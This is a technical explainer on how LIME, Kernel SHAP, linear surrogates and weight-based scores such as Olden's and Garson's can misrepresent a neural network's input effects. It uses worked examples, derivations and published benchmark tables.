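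For a linear function, both papers find that each coefficient is proportional to the slope for that input, but the constant of proportionality differs between inputs, so one cannot safely compare the coefficients with each other. *Explaining the Explainer* gives the example of 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight other inputs that have no effect. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients at one explained point are about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x2 disappears. The surrogate's output at the explained point also generally differs from the model's, however many copies one uses.

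In the default version, the kernel width does not affect the coefficients of a linear function. The constant is the average sampled value in the input's own bin minus the mean of the other bins' averages, so it can be zero when the input lies in a central bin. Garreau and von Luxburg drew training data evenly between −10 and 10 and explained one prediction of a linear model with ten inputs. With four bins, the coefficients matched the theory and were clearly different from zero. With five bins, all ten were close to zero because the middle bin's average equals the mean of the others. A user who changed only the number of bins could conclude that none of the inputs mattered.

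In tabular LIME, an input that the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But an input that the model does use can also get a coefficient of zero, as the five-bin example shows.

For models in general, two inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, and an explanation can change abruptly when an input crosses a bin edge. The kernel width can also affect the explanation. For a smooth nonlinear model of wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied. Their formula implies that the width cancels out for a sum of one-input functions, such as the running network, as it does for linear functions.

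They also found misleading artefacts for models that cut the input space into boxes and give one output per box, as decision trees do. For example, suppose a model with one input outputs 1 if x is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and the bins are the same as before. At x = 1.2 the output is 0, and small changes to x have no effect. But "x is between 1 and 2" gets a coefficient of +0.5, because half of the copies in that bin have an output of 1 and none of the copies in other bins do. The coefficient is the same at x = 1.8, where the output is 1.

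All these results describe limits as the number of copies grows. For ten inputs and four bins, the general theorem's guarantee requires more than 10^16 copies. The experiments agree well with the theory at 5,000 copies, so the guarantee is evidently very conservative, but it does not cover a typical run.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, also fits a linear model to zeros and ones. A 1 means that an input keeps its value, and a 0 means that a baseline value or values drawn from a dataset replace it. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that Kernel SHAP differs from LIME in having no bins and in how it weights the samples. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, give the weight for a sample with k of its d inputs switched on:

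weight = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d. With six inputs, a sample with one input on has a weight of 1/6, while a sample with three on has a weight of 1/36. For k = 0 and k = d the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the linear model must match the network exactly when all inputs are off and when all are on.

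With these weights, the coefficients are the inputs' Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the change in output from switching that input on, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be switched on one at a time. The coefficients match these values exactly if the fit includes all 2^d combinations of the d inputs. With many inputs, one has to sample the combinations, so the coefficients are approximate.

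For the saturated function 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Kernel SHAP gives each input a score of ½, whereas slopes and a narrow local fit give zero. The output is 0 with both inputs off and 1 in the other three cases, so the constant must be 0 and the coefficients must add up to 1. The two cases with one input on have equal weights, so the fit minimises (1 − φ1)² + (1 − φ2)² subject to that sum, which gives φ1 = φ2 = ½.

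However, the linear model itself fits badly. It predicts ½ when only one input is on, but the function outputs 1. Shapley values guarantee completeness even when the function isn't additive.

Nanduri and colleagues trained a network to detect power-system faults from six current and voltage readings. They report a fidelity of 1.00 for Kernel SHAP, but they measured it by comparing the network's output with the constant plus the sum of the scores, and the fit largely forces these to agree. The saturated function would also score 1.00. Their measure for LIME, the R² over altered copies of the input, is more demanding. They report that LIME worked poorly for a second network, which predicts buildings' energy use, and attribute this to a very nonlinear relation between building type and energy use.

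### Fitted slopes as average gradients

One can also fit the linear model to the raw input values, without bins or switches. The coefficients are then closely related to the gradient. When the samples are Gaussian, the relation is exact and follows from Stein's identity. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without bins gives explanations close to those of gradient-based methods.

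For one input with mean m and standard deviation s, the Gaussian density p satisfies p′(x) = −(x − m)/s² · p(x). Integration by parts then gives

average of (x − m)·f(x) = s² × average of f′(x)

The left side is the covariance of x and f(x). The least-squares slope is this covariance divided by the variance s², so it equals the average of f′ over the samples' distribution. With several Gaussian inputs, each coefficient is the average partial derivative of f with respect to that input, even if the inputs are correlated.

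This holds in the limit of many samples and without a penalty. It still holds if f has corners, but not if f has jumps. For example, a decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but a line fitted across one of its jumps has a nonzero slope.

### The width of the neighbourhood

Stein's identity gives the effect of the neighbourhood's width on the fitted slope. Let the samples for x1 in the running network follow a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation s. The slope of |x1| is +1 for positive samples and −1 for negative ones, so the fitted slope is the share of positive samples minus the share of negative ones. This equals 2Φ(0.5/s) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. In the table, x2 has the same standard deviation as x1 and varies independently.

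| Standard deviation | Positive samples of x1 | Fitted slope for x1 | Fitted slope for x2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

At widths above about 0.74, x2 gets a larger coefficient than x1, so changing the width alone can reverse the ranking. The value of 0.20 is correct as the average slope over a wide region, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of raising x1 slightly from 0.5. Users therefore need to know the width to interpret such a coefficient.

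LIME's weighting can also shift the neighbourhood away from the input. If the samples come from a Gaussian with the data's mean m and standard deviation s, and a Gaussian kernel of width ν weights them by their distance from the input x, the effective distribution is a Gaussian centred between m and x. *Explaining the Explainer* gives the centre as (ν²·m + s²·x)/(ν² + s²). With m = 0, s = ν = 1 and x1 = 0.5, the centre is 0.25 and the effective standard deviation is 0.71. The fitted slope for the function |x1| is then 0.28, compared with 0.52 for samples of the same spread centred on 0.5.

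When the samples come from the whole data range, few lie close to the input. A very narrow kernel then leaves the fit with little information, and a regularization penalty can dominate it. Some newer versions of LIME therefore draw their samples near the input.

### How well the linear fits do in practice

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to random sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME. Two runs on the same prediction can produce different coefficients if they use different copies of the input. More recent measurements suggest that, for tabular data, poor fit can be a bigger problem than variation between runs.

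Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared a linear surrogate with a neural decision tree for explaining a network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. A neural decision tree has gradual splits that training can adjust together. They measured fidelity as the R² on altered copies of each input. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the coefficients from repeated runs, where 1 means the coefficients always keep the same proportions.

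| Dataset | Linear fidelity | Linear stability | Neural tree fidelity | Neural tree stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.997 | 0.785 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.994 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.999 | 0.518 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.980 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.984 | 0.632 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
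| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave nearly the same coefficients on every run but explained only 30% of the variance in the network's outputs. Getting similar coefficients from repeated runs of LIME is therefore weak evidence that they are right. DLIME, a variant without random sampling, had a stability of exactly 1 on all eight datasets but a fidelity of 0.26 on California Housing.

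Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the network's depth on five datasets. The linear surrogate's R² fell fastest as they added layers, and with three or more hidden layers it was often below 0.2. The fit of ordinary decision trees levelled off or declined after two or three layers, while neural trees kept a much better fit. The size of the linear surrogate's drop is uncertain, because its R² never falls below 0.24 in the main comparison, which uses a network with four hidden layers. The fit also depends on the dataset, since the same architecture gave a linear R² of 0.89 on Diabetes and 0.24 on Digits.

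### What splines and trees gain

Neural trees fitted better than linear surrogates on seven of the eight datasets and raised the average R² from 0.51 to 0.75. But GLIME, a variant that keeps the linear model and draws its samples closer to the input, averaged 0.66. Better sampling may therefore account for more than half of the gain, although a smaller neighbourhood is also easier to fit.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) provides a better test of the surrogate itself. Its method, HF-LIME, fits a spline made of hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a point called a knot and rise in a straight line on the other. HF-LIME draws samples from a ball around the input, a technique taken from LEMON. Because LEMON fits a linear surrogate, comparing the two methods shows roughly what the spline adds.

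The tests covered five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) between surrogate and model on 50,000 new samples per prediction. HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON's RMSE was 47% lower than LIME's, so a large part of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME came from sampling.

The gain was smaller for neural networks at LIME's default width. Averaging their results for a network with three hidden layers over the five datasets gives:

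| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | HF-LIME's reduction against LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.173 | 0.126 | 27% |
| LIME's default | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 | 5% |

These are errors in predicted probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so an average error of 0.241 is large. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, or 2.7 for the 13 inputs of the Wine data. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this is too wide to count as local. On the Breast Cancer data, LEMON's linear surrogate was more accurate than the spline at the default width, with an RMSE of 0.228 against 0.287.

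Using a symbolic formula as the local surrogate can also improve the fit. *SymTorch* (2026) compared LIME with SLIME, which searches for such a formula. On networks trained on eight tabular datasets, with five inputs explained per dataset, SLIME matched the networks' outputs on new nearby samples much more closely than LIME did.

A more complex surrogate makes the explanation harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, and suggests adding plots or short rule sets when a complex surrogate is necessary. Shrestha and colleagues consider splines about as interpretable as linear models, which seems fair when there are only a few hinges. In the running example, hinges at zero reproduce |x1| exactly, and it is easy to see that the output rises as x1 moves away from zero in either direction.

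Condensing the hinges into one score per input can destroy this information. HF-LIME takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the contributions for each input. Simply adding the coefficients would give x1 a score of 1 + 1 = 2 wherever the input lies. A spline can also represent 0.5·x2 as two hinges with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5, and adding these would give x2 a score of zero. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos avoid this problem by defining the neural tree's explanation as its gradient at the input. This again gives one slope per input, but the slope is now the surrogate's.

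## How omitted nonlinear terms bias the fitted coefficients

If a linear surrogate leaves out a nonlinear term that is correlated with an input it keeps, least squares can give that input a coefficient of the wrong size or sign. The coefficient includes part of the missing term's effect, as it does in ordinary regression when an analyst leaves out a relevant variable. This bias can remain even with unlimited samples and no penalty.

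### Deriving the bias

Split the network's function into a linear part and a remainder:

f(x) = a + b·x + r(x)

Here a is a constant, b holds one slope per input, and r(x) is everything else. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and let Cov(x, f) list the covariance of each input with the output. The least-squares slopes are then

Σ⁻¹·Cov(x, f) = Σ⁻¹·(Σb + Cov(x, r)) = b + Σ⁻¹·Cov(x, r)

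The last term is the omitted-nonlinearity bias. It equals the slopes from regressing r(x) on the inputs, so the surrogate includes whatever part of r(x) a linear model can fit.

*Long Story Short* (2021) defines omitted variable bias in linear models as the difference between the coefficients of a "short" regression, which controls only for observed variables, and those of a "long" one, which also controls for unobserved variables. Here the long regression would add r(x). The user can look for r(x) because it is a function of inputs they already have, which is rarely possible with an unobserved variable.

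"Omitted-nonlinearity bias" is a descriptive name and doesn't seem to be an established term. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, calls a closely related quantity misspecification bias. Econometricians use "neglected nonlinearity", which appears in the title of a 1993 paper listed in Exaly's *Halbert White publication by citations*. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, show that least-squares slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function being approximated is nonlinear. They cite an earlier discussion in White (1980), *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*.

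### Bias relative to what?

The split into b and r(x) is not unique, because any b works if r(x) is defined as the remainder. Buja and colleagues set b to the least-squares slopes, which makes the remainder uncorrelated with every input and the bias zero for any function. A coefficient is therefore biased only relative to a stated target, such as the slope at one input or the average slope over a dataset.

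If x1 in the running network, |x1| + 0.5·x2, is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, a linear fit gives it a coefficient of 0, as in the nine-row dataset earlier. This coefficient correctly estimates the average slope, but it has a bias of −1 as an estimate of the slope at (1, 1), which is +1. The formula gives the same bias. With b1 = 1, the remainder is |x1| − x1, and its covariance with x1 is −2/3. Dividing by the variance of x1, 2/3, gives −1.

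### A coefficient twice its true size

The slope for x2 in the running network is 0.5 everywhere, so any sensible target for its coefficient is 0.5. Let x2 = |x1| + e, where e is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 2/9. The omitted term is |x1|, which also has variance 2/9.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope in the network | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the input | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Covariance with the omitted term | 0 | 2/9 |
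| Bias (covariance ÷ variance) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fitted coefficient | 0 | 1.0 |

Dividing by the variance is enough here because x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. The surrogate is 1/3 + 0·x1 + 1.0·x2, with an R² of 0.80. It predicts that raising x2 by 1 raises the output by 1, but the output rises by only 0.5. It also suggests that x1 doesn't matter.

The surrogate uses x2 as a stand-in for |x1|. Including x1 in the surrogate does not prevent this, since a regression on x2 alone also gives x2 a coefficient of 1.0. If the network ignored x2 and computed only |x1|, the fit would still give x2 a coefficient of 0.5. Goff (2014), in *The Bias from Misspecification of Control Variables as Linear*, shows that entering nonlinear controls linearly can in other cases cause more bias than leaving them out, or no bias at all.

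If x2 had the same variance but were independent of x1, its coefficient would return to 0.5. The coefficient for x1 would still be 0, and R² would fall to 0.33, so the fit with the better coefficients has the lower fidelity. Changing the variance of e shows how little R² reveals about the bias:

| Variance of e | Fitted coefficient for x2 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| 0.222 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
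| 2.222 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The coefficient is furthest from 0.5 in the best fit, because x2 is almost a copy of |x1| there. The other two fits have nearly the same R² but very different biases.

### The role of relations among the inputs

Kunievsky derives a general formula for the coefficient of one input, T, in a regression that also includes other inputs. Let μ be the average of T given the other inputs, and let Δ be the difference between μ and the best linear prediction of T from those inputs. The coefficient for T is

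[Cov(f, T − μ) + Cov(f, Δ)] / [average variance of T given the other inputs + Var(Δ)]

The part with T − μ is a weighted sum of the function's slopes with respect to T. The weights are never negative, but they add up to less than 1 if Δ varies, which shrinks the estimate. The part with Δ is the misspecification bias.

For x2 in the running network, μ is |x1|. The best linear prediction of x2 from x1 is the constant 2/3, so Δ is |x1| − 2/3. The denominator is 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9. The slope part is (1/9)/(4/9) = 0.25, half the true slope, and the misspecification part is (1/3)/(4/9) = 0.75. They add up to the fitted coefficient of 1.0. The net bias of 0.5 is therefore the sum of −0.25 from the shrunken slope part and +0.75 from the misspecification part.

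Kunievsky also ran simulations with one input besides T, called X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 5. T was a function of X plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each of the 300 runs used a million draws.

| Average of T given X | Average outcome | Weighted average slope for T | Fitted coefficient for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(X) | sin²(T) + X | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| exp(X) | T + exp(X) | 1 | 1.997 |
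| sin(X) | sin²(X) + X² | 0 | −0.512 |

In the middle row, the coefficient doubles for the same reason as in the running network, with exp(X) in place of |x1|. In the last row, T has no effect on the outcome, yet it gets a sizeable negative coefficient. A million draws leave almost no sampling error, so more data would not correct these coefficients.

Kunievsky considers a regression of children's years of schooling on their parents' income and education. Income rises roughly exponentially with education, so a straight line underestimates the income of highly educated parents. Their children also tend to stay in school longer. The income coefficient can therefore pick up some of the effect of education, even though the regression includes education.

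### When the bias disappears

If the function is linear, nothing is missing and the coefficients are right. Kunievsky's formula shows that the bias also disappears for a nonlinear function if Δ is zero, meaning that a linear model can predict the average of T from the other inputs without error. This is true in several cases:

- The inputs are independent.
- The inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, or another distribution whose contours of equal density are ellipses.
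- The other inputs are discrete, and the surrogate has a separate term for every combination of their values.

The coefficient is then a weighted average of the function's slopes for that input, but the weights need not match the data's density. For a single input, the weights are highest at its mean and fall to zero at the ends of its range. For example, if x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the plain average slope of |x1| is 0.50, but least squares gives 0.69 because the negative values lie at one end of the range and count for less. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's identity implies that the two averages are equal.

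If the inputs are sampled independently, any input the network doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero. Σ is then diagonal, so each coefficient is the input's covariance with the output divided by the input's variance. The output is independent of an unused input, so their covariance is zero. This holds for tabular LIME because it draws each input separately.

Independent sampling may produce many samples unlike anything in the data. Suppose e in the example above is always −0.47 or +0.47. Then x2 is −0.47 or 0.47 whenever x1 is 0, and 0.53 or 1.47 whenever x1 is −1 or 1. Drawing x1 and x2 independently from these values produces a combination that never occurs in the data 44% of the time. This does no harm in the running example because the network behaves the same way everywhere. But a trained network may behave arbitrarily on such combinations, and the surrogate would then describe behaviour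 that no real case would trigger. Independent sampling also doesn't stop opposite slopes from cancelling, so x1 still gets a coefficient of 0.

### Omitted interactions

An interaction is an effect of one input that depends on the value of another. The simplest case is f = x1·x2, where the slope for x1 is x2. If the inputs are independent with means m1 and m2, the function can be rewritten as

x1·x2 = m1·m2 + m2·(x1 − m1) + m1·(x2 − m2) + (x1 − m1)·(x2 − m2)

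The last term is uncorrelated with both inputs, so least squares gives x1 a coefficient of m2 and x2 a coefficient of m1. These coefficients are correct average slopes, but they depend on the data as much as on the function.

Let both inputs have a variance of 1 and let x1 have a mean of 0. The surrogate is 3·x1 if x2 averages 3, and −3·x1 if x2 averages −3. The R² is 0.90 in both cases, so a user with only one of these datasets would see a good fit and no sign that the direction could reverse. Buja and colleagues note that, for this reason, two studies with the same inputs and outcome can reach different coefficients without contradicting each other. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) also attributes the problem to the combination of a wrong model and inputs whose location varies.

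Attributions that switch inputs on and off have a related problem, which is that they can give different functions the same scores. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Kernel SHAP gives each input ½ for both x1·x2 and the saturated function 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2).

| Inputs switched on | x1·x2 | 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2) | Additive model for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
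| x2 only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one input from the product lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing one from the saturated function changes nothing. Someone who sees only the two scores of ½ can't tell whether both inputs are necessary or either one is sufficient. The scores divide credit fairly, but they don't predict the effect of removing one input.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, give an example from image recognition. An image classifier gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. LIME divided the picture into 11 segments, and the two most important, which were adjacent, scored 0.4 and 0.3. With only the top segment visible and the mean colour of each other segment covering it, the probability was still 77%. With both visible, it was 81%, so the segment with a score of 0.3 added only 4 percentage points. (The paper describes the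 two segments as "left out". This seems to mean left out of the covering, since it reports a rise from 77%.)

Redundancy between neighbouring segments would explain this, but so might the way segments were covered. Sokol and Flach point out that mean-colour patches leave outlines that the classifier may recognise. When they covered the other segments in black, the classifier's top prediction changed to Siberian husky.

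### The linearity score

Eshbaugh defines a network's linearity score as the fidelity of its best global linear surrogate. The experiments compared three models on each dataset: a ReLU network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline fitted directly to the real targets.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Network's R² on targets | Linear baseline's R² | Surrogate's R² |
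|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·sin(x) plus noise, x from −4 to 4 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The function x·sin(x) has the same value at x and −x, so its rising and falling parts cancel in a linear fit, as they do for |x1|. On the insurance data, the surrogate explains 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but predicts actual costs less well than either of the other two models.

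Part of this result is unavoidable, because the linear baseline is by definition the best linear predictor of the targets on the data used to fit it, so no linear surrogate can beat it there. The network's advantage over the baseline must come from nonlinearity, which a linear surrogate can't reproduce. The 8% of variance that the surrogate misses can easily include an advantage of 0.09 in R².

The size of the surrogate's shortfall is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the data used for scoring, the 0.11 gap between them would mean that adding a linear function of the inputs to the network's output could raise the network's R² for costs from 0.87 to 0.98. That seems implausible, so some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the models.

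In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained models of California house prices on the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested them on the lowest and highest 10% as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 for middle and high incomes but 0.29 for low incomes. The surrogate's prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's at middle incomes but 0.086 lower at high incomes, because the network predicted badly there. A surrogate can therefore predict much worse than the network, or somewhat better, at the same linearity score.

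These experiments test predictions of the real targets, not whether the surrogate's coefficients match the network's slopes. A surrogate can predict house prices poorly and still describe the network correctly. The evidence that a high-fidelity surrogate can have wrong coefficients comes from cases where the slopes are known, such as the network in the running example.

### Testing an additive surrogate on interactions

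In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested a surrogate that allows curves but not interactions. Their method extends Integrated Gradients to inputs that influence each other, as when one gene regulates another. It credits each input for its direct effect on the network's output and for its indirect effect through other inputs. To compute the indirect effect, a surrogate predicts each input from its causes, called its parents. The surrogate therefore models relations among the inputs and leaves the network unchanged.

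The surrogate adds up a separate curve for each parent, so it can represent a curved effect of each parent but not a product of parents. Michiels and colleagues generated data in which some inputs depended on their parents through w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w1·w2·x1·x2, and others through a purely linear relation, as a control. They computed each indirect effect with both the true relation and the surrogate, then correlated the difference between the two results with the product of the two parents. In another test, they removed one parent from the causal graph.

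| Parents in the graph | True relation | Inputs tested | Mean size of correlation | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | interaction | 31 | 0.574 | 0.286 |
| All | linear | 33 | 0.086 | 0.288 |
| One removed | interaction | 42 | 0.264 | 0.739 |
| One removed | linear | 48 | 0.085 | 0.789 |

The correlations show that the surrogate makes a systematic error when it leaves out an interaction. With all parents present, the correlation was statistically significant for 94% of the inputs with interactions. It was also significant for 18% of the linear controls, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Michiels and colleagues say that their significance tests treat related samples as independent, which may explain the excess, but the difference between 0.574 and 0.086 is still large.

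In these tests, omitting an interaction changed the pattern of the errors more than their size. The median relative error was about 29% both with and without interactions, and Michiels and colleagues attribute it to general problems of fit, such as limited training. When they removed a parent, the error rose above 70% in both groups because the surrogate lost that parent's whole contribution. In the main benchmark, the learned surrogate ranked inputs by causal effect almost as well as the true relations did.

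### What a biased coefficient can still describe

Buja and colleagues defend linear fits to nonlinear functions against the statistician David Freedman, who questioned why anyone should care about the precision of an estimate of the wrong quantity. They reply that the quantity isn't wrong and only needs a suitable interpretation.

With one input, the least-squares slope is a weighted average over all pairs of cases. Each pair contributes its difference in output divided by its difference in input, weighted by the squared difference in input. With several inputs, the same holds for each input after we subtract the part of it that the other inputs linearly predict. In the running network, the coefficient of 1.0 for x2 is correct in this sense, because outputs differ by a weighted average of 1.0 per unit of x2 across pairs of cases.

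Such a summary is useful to someone who wants to know which cases tend to get high outputs. An insurer's auditor, for example, may care that premiums rise with a customer characteristic even if the network responds to something correlated with it. Michiels and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe their method as true to the data and not meant for debugging a model's idiosyncrasies.

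Even with this defence, the coefficient isn't faithful, because it doesn't predict what happens when x2 changes and x1 stays the same. Kunievsky argues that people usually read coefficients as predictions of this kind, and that a line can fit a function's values well but approximate its slopes poorly.

Sometimes a function has no overall direction for a slope to summarise. Buja and colleagues give the example of x² with inputs spread symmetrically around zero, where the fitted slope is zero. If all inputs are positive, the slope is positive and gives the correct direction. If their mean is also large compared with their spread, the line is an excellent approximation.

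### Checking for the bias

Plotting the surrogate's errors against each input is an easy first check for omitted nonlinear terms. Most networks' outputs contain no noise, so any error of an unpenalised least-squares surrogate is due to nonlinearity. In the running network with correlated inputs, the average error is −0.33 at x1 = 0 and +0.17 at x1 = −1 and x1 = 1, which shows the V shape that the surrogate omits.

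These plots can miss interactions. If the omitted term is x1·x2 and the inputs are independent with mean zero, the average error is zero at every value of x1 and every value of x2, so one also has to plot the errors against the product. Buja and colleagues also warn that in models with many inputs, the distribution of the errors can look satisfactory even when the model is wrong.

One can also add squares and products of the inputs and see whether the original coefficients change. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that a linear fit approximates the true function better as one adds more transformed inputs. When x1 takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, its square equals |x1|, so adding x1² lowers the coefficient for x2 from 1.0 to exactly 0.5. If x1 can also be −2 or 2, and e again has the same variance as |x1|, adding x1² lowers the coefficient to 0.58, which removes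 most of the bias but not all of it, because a square can't reproduce the corner in |x1| exactly.

With d inputs there are d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products, or 465 extra terms for 30 inputs. The original coefficients also change meaning. Once the surrogate contains x1·x2, the slope for x1 depends on x2, so the coefficient for x1 is no longer its slope everywhere. For users who care about one input, Kunievsky suggests adding to the regression only an estimate of that input's average given the other inputs. For x2 in the running network, that means adding |x1|, which again gives x2 a coefficient of 0.5.

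Refitting on different data tests the coefficients more directly. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, call a fitted quantity well specified if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. Restricting the running example to cases where x1 is 0 or 1 changes the coefficients from (0, 1.0) to (1, 0.5). Restricting it to cases where x1 is −1 or 0 gives (−1, 0.5). These changes show that the original fit averaged over different slopes and that x2's coefficient included some of the effect of an omitted term.

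Coefficients that stay stable on new data are reassuring only if the new data differ enough from the old. Almost any smooth function looks linear over a narrow range, and two datasets with the same relation between x1 and x2 will produce the same bias. Small standard errors, like LIME's stability between runs, are weak reassurance because a biased coefficient may vary little between samples.

Unlike most subjects of statistical study, a network also lets us change an input and observe the result. If we raise x2 slightly in each case while holding x1 fixed, the average change in the example network's output per unit of x2 is 0.5, whatever the correlation between the inputs. A fitted coefficient of 1.0 for x2 would not match this average.

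## Multiplying the raw weights from input to output

Computing slopes and fitting surrogates both require running the network on some inputs, but an older group of methods needs only the trained weights. These methods spread through ecology and hydrology when most networks in those fields had a single hidden layer, and researchers still use them. The best known are Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, and the connection-weight product of Olden and colleagues, from the early 2000s.

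### Olden's product

Let w_ih be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v_h the weight from h to the output. Olden's score for input i is

the sum, over all hidden units h, of w_ih × v_h

Users read the sign as the direction of the input's effect and the size as its strength. For the running network, |x1| + 0.5·x2, the products are:

| Hidden unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Weight to output | Product for x1 | Product for x2 |
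|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h4 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Olden's score | | | | 0 | 1.0 |

The score for x1 is 0 because its two paths cancel, although its slope is +1 or −1 everywhere except at the corner. The score for x2 is twice its true slope because h3 and h4 are never on together, yet the sum counts both. (A least-squares fit also gave 0 and 1.0 when x2 was correlated with |x1|, but for a different reason. No data enter the calculation here.)

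The signed product was in use before Olden named it. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, attribute a version of it to Yoon and colleagues, who also divided each input's sum by a total over all inputs.

The method extends easily to several hidden layers. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, define it layer by layer. The output unit starts with a score of 1, and each unit below it receives the sum of its outgoing weights, each multiplied by the score of the unit it leads to. This is the same as multiplying all the layers' weight matrices together. The calculation ignores every bias and activation function, and it gives one set of scores for the whole network.

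The innsight software can also multiply these scores by the input values to explain a single prediction. For the running network at (2, 1), the resulting scores are 0 and 1.0, so they add up to 1.0, while the output is 2.5. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* describes another extension, which adds the direct weights to the sum when some inputs connect directly to the output. The page advises caution because the original method did not cover such networks.

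### Two versions of Garson's algorithm

Garson's algorithm uses the sizes of the weights and discards their signs. It first works out how much of each hidden unit's incoming weight belongs to each input:

share_ih = |w_ih| / (the sum of |w_kh| over all inputs k)

It then adds up each input's shares over the hidden units and rescales the totals to sum to 100%. Published versions differ in whether they multiply each share by |v_h|, the size of the hidden unit's output weight, before adding.

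The difference is easy to miss because many papers appear to include the output weight. For example, Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks*, divide |w_ih·v_h| by the sum of |w_kh·v_h| over all inputs. But |v_h| is a factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator, so it cancels, and a hidden unit with an output weight of zero then counts as much as any other.

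Mak and Blanning, who cite Garson's article directly, print a formula that keeps the output weight. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, give both formulas, but they describe the one in which the output weight cancels out as the original and the other as a modification. Part of the confusion may arise because Garson's article is hard to find. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes report that it is unavailable and take the details from later papers, including one by Goh from 1995. R Documentation credits Goh with modifying the algorithm. Anyone who reports a Garson score should therefore print the formula used.

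In the running example, each hidden unit receives only one input, so that input's share is 100%. If the output weight cancels out of the formula, x1 and x2 each have two full shares and score 50%. If the output weight stays in, x1 gets 1 + 1 = 2 and x2 gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so they score 67% and 33%.

The second result has the same proportions as the true slopes, 1 and 0.5, but only because all the weights into the hidden units have magnitude 1. Shrinking x2's input weights to 0.001 and −0.001 would turn the network into |x1| + 0.0005·x2. Garson's scores would still be 50/50 or 67/33, because all the incoming weight of two units would still come from x2.

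Keeping the output weight in Garson's score causes another problem with ReLU. Multiplying the weights into h1 and h2 by ten and dividing their output weights by ten doesn't change the network's output for any input, but it lowers the score for x1 from 67% to 17%. Olden's score does not change, because each product stays the same. The version of Garson's score in which the output weight cancels does not change either.

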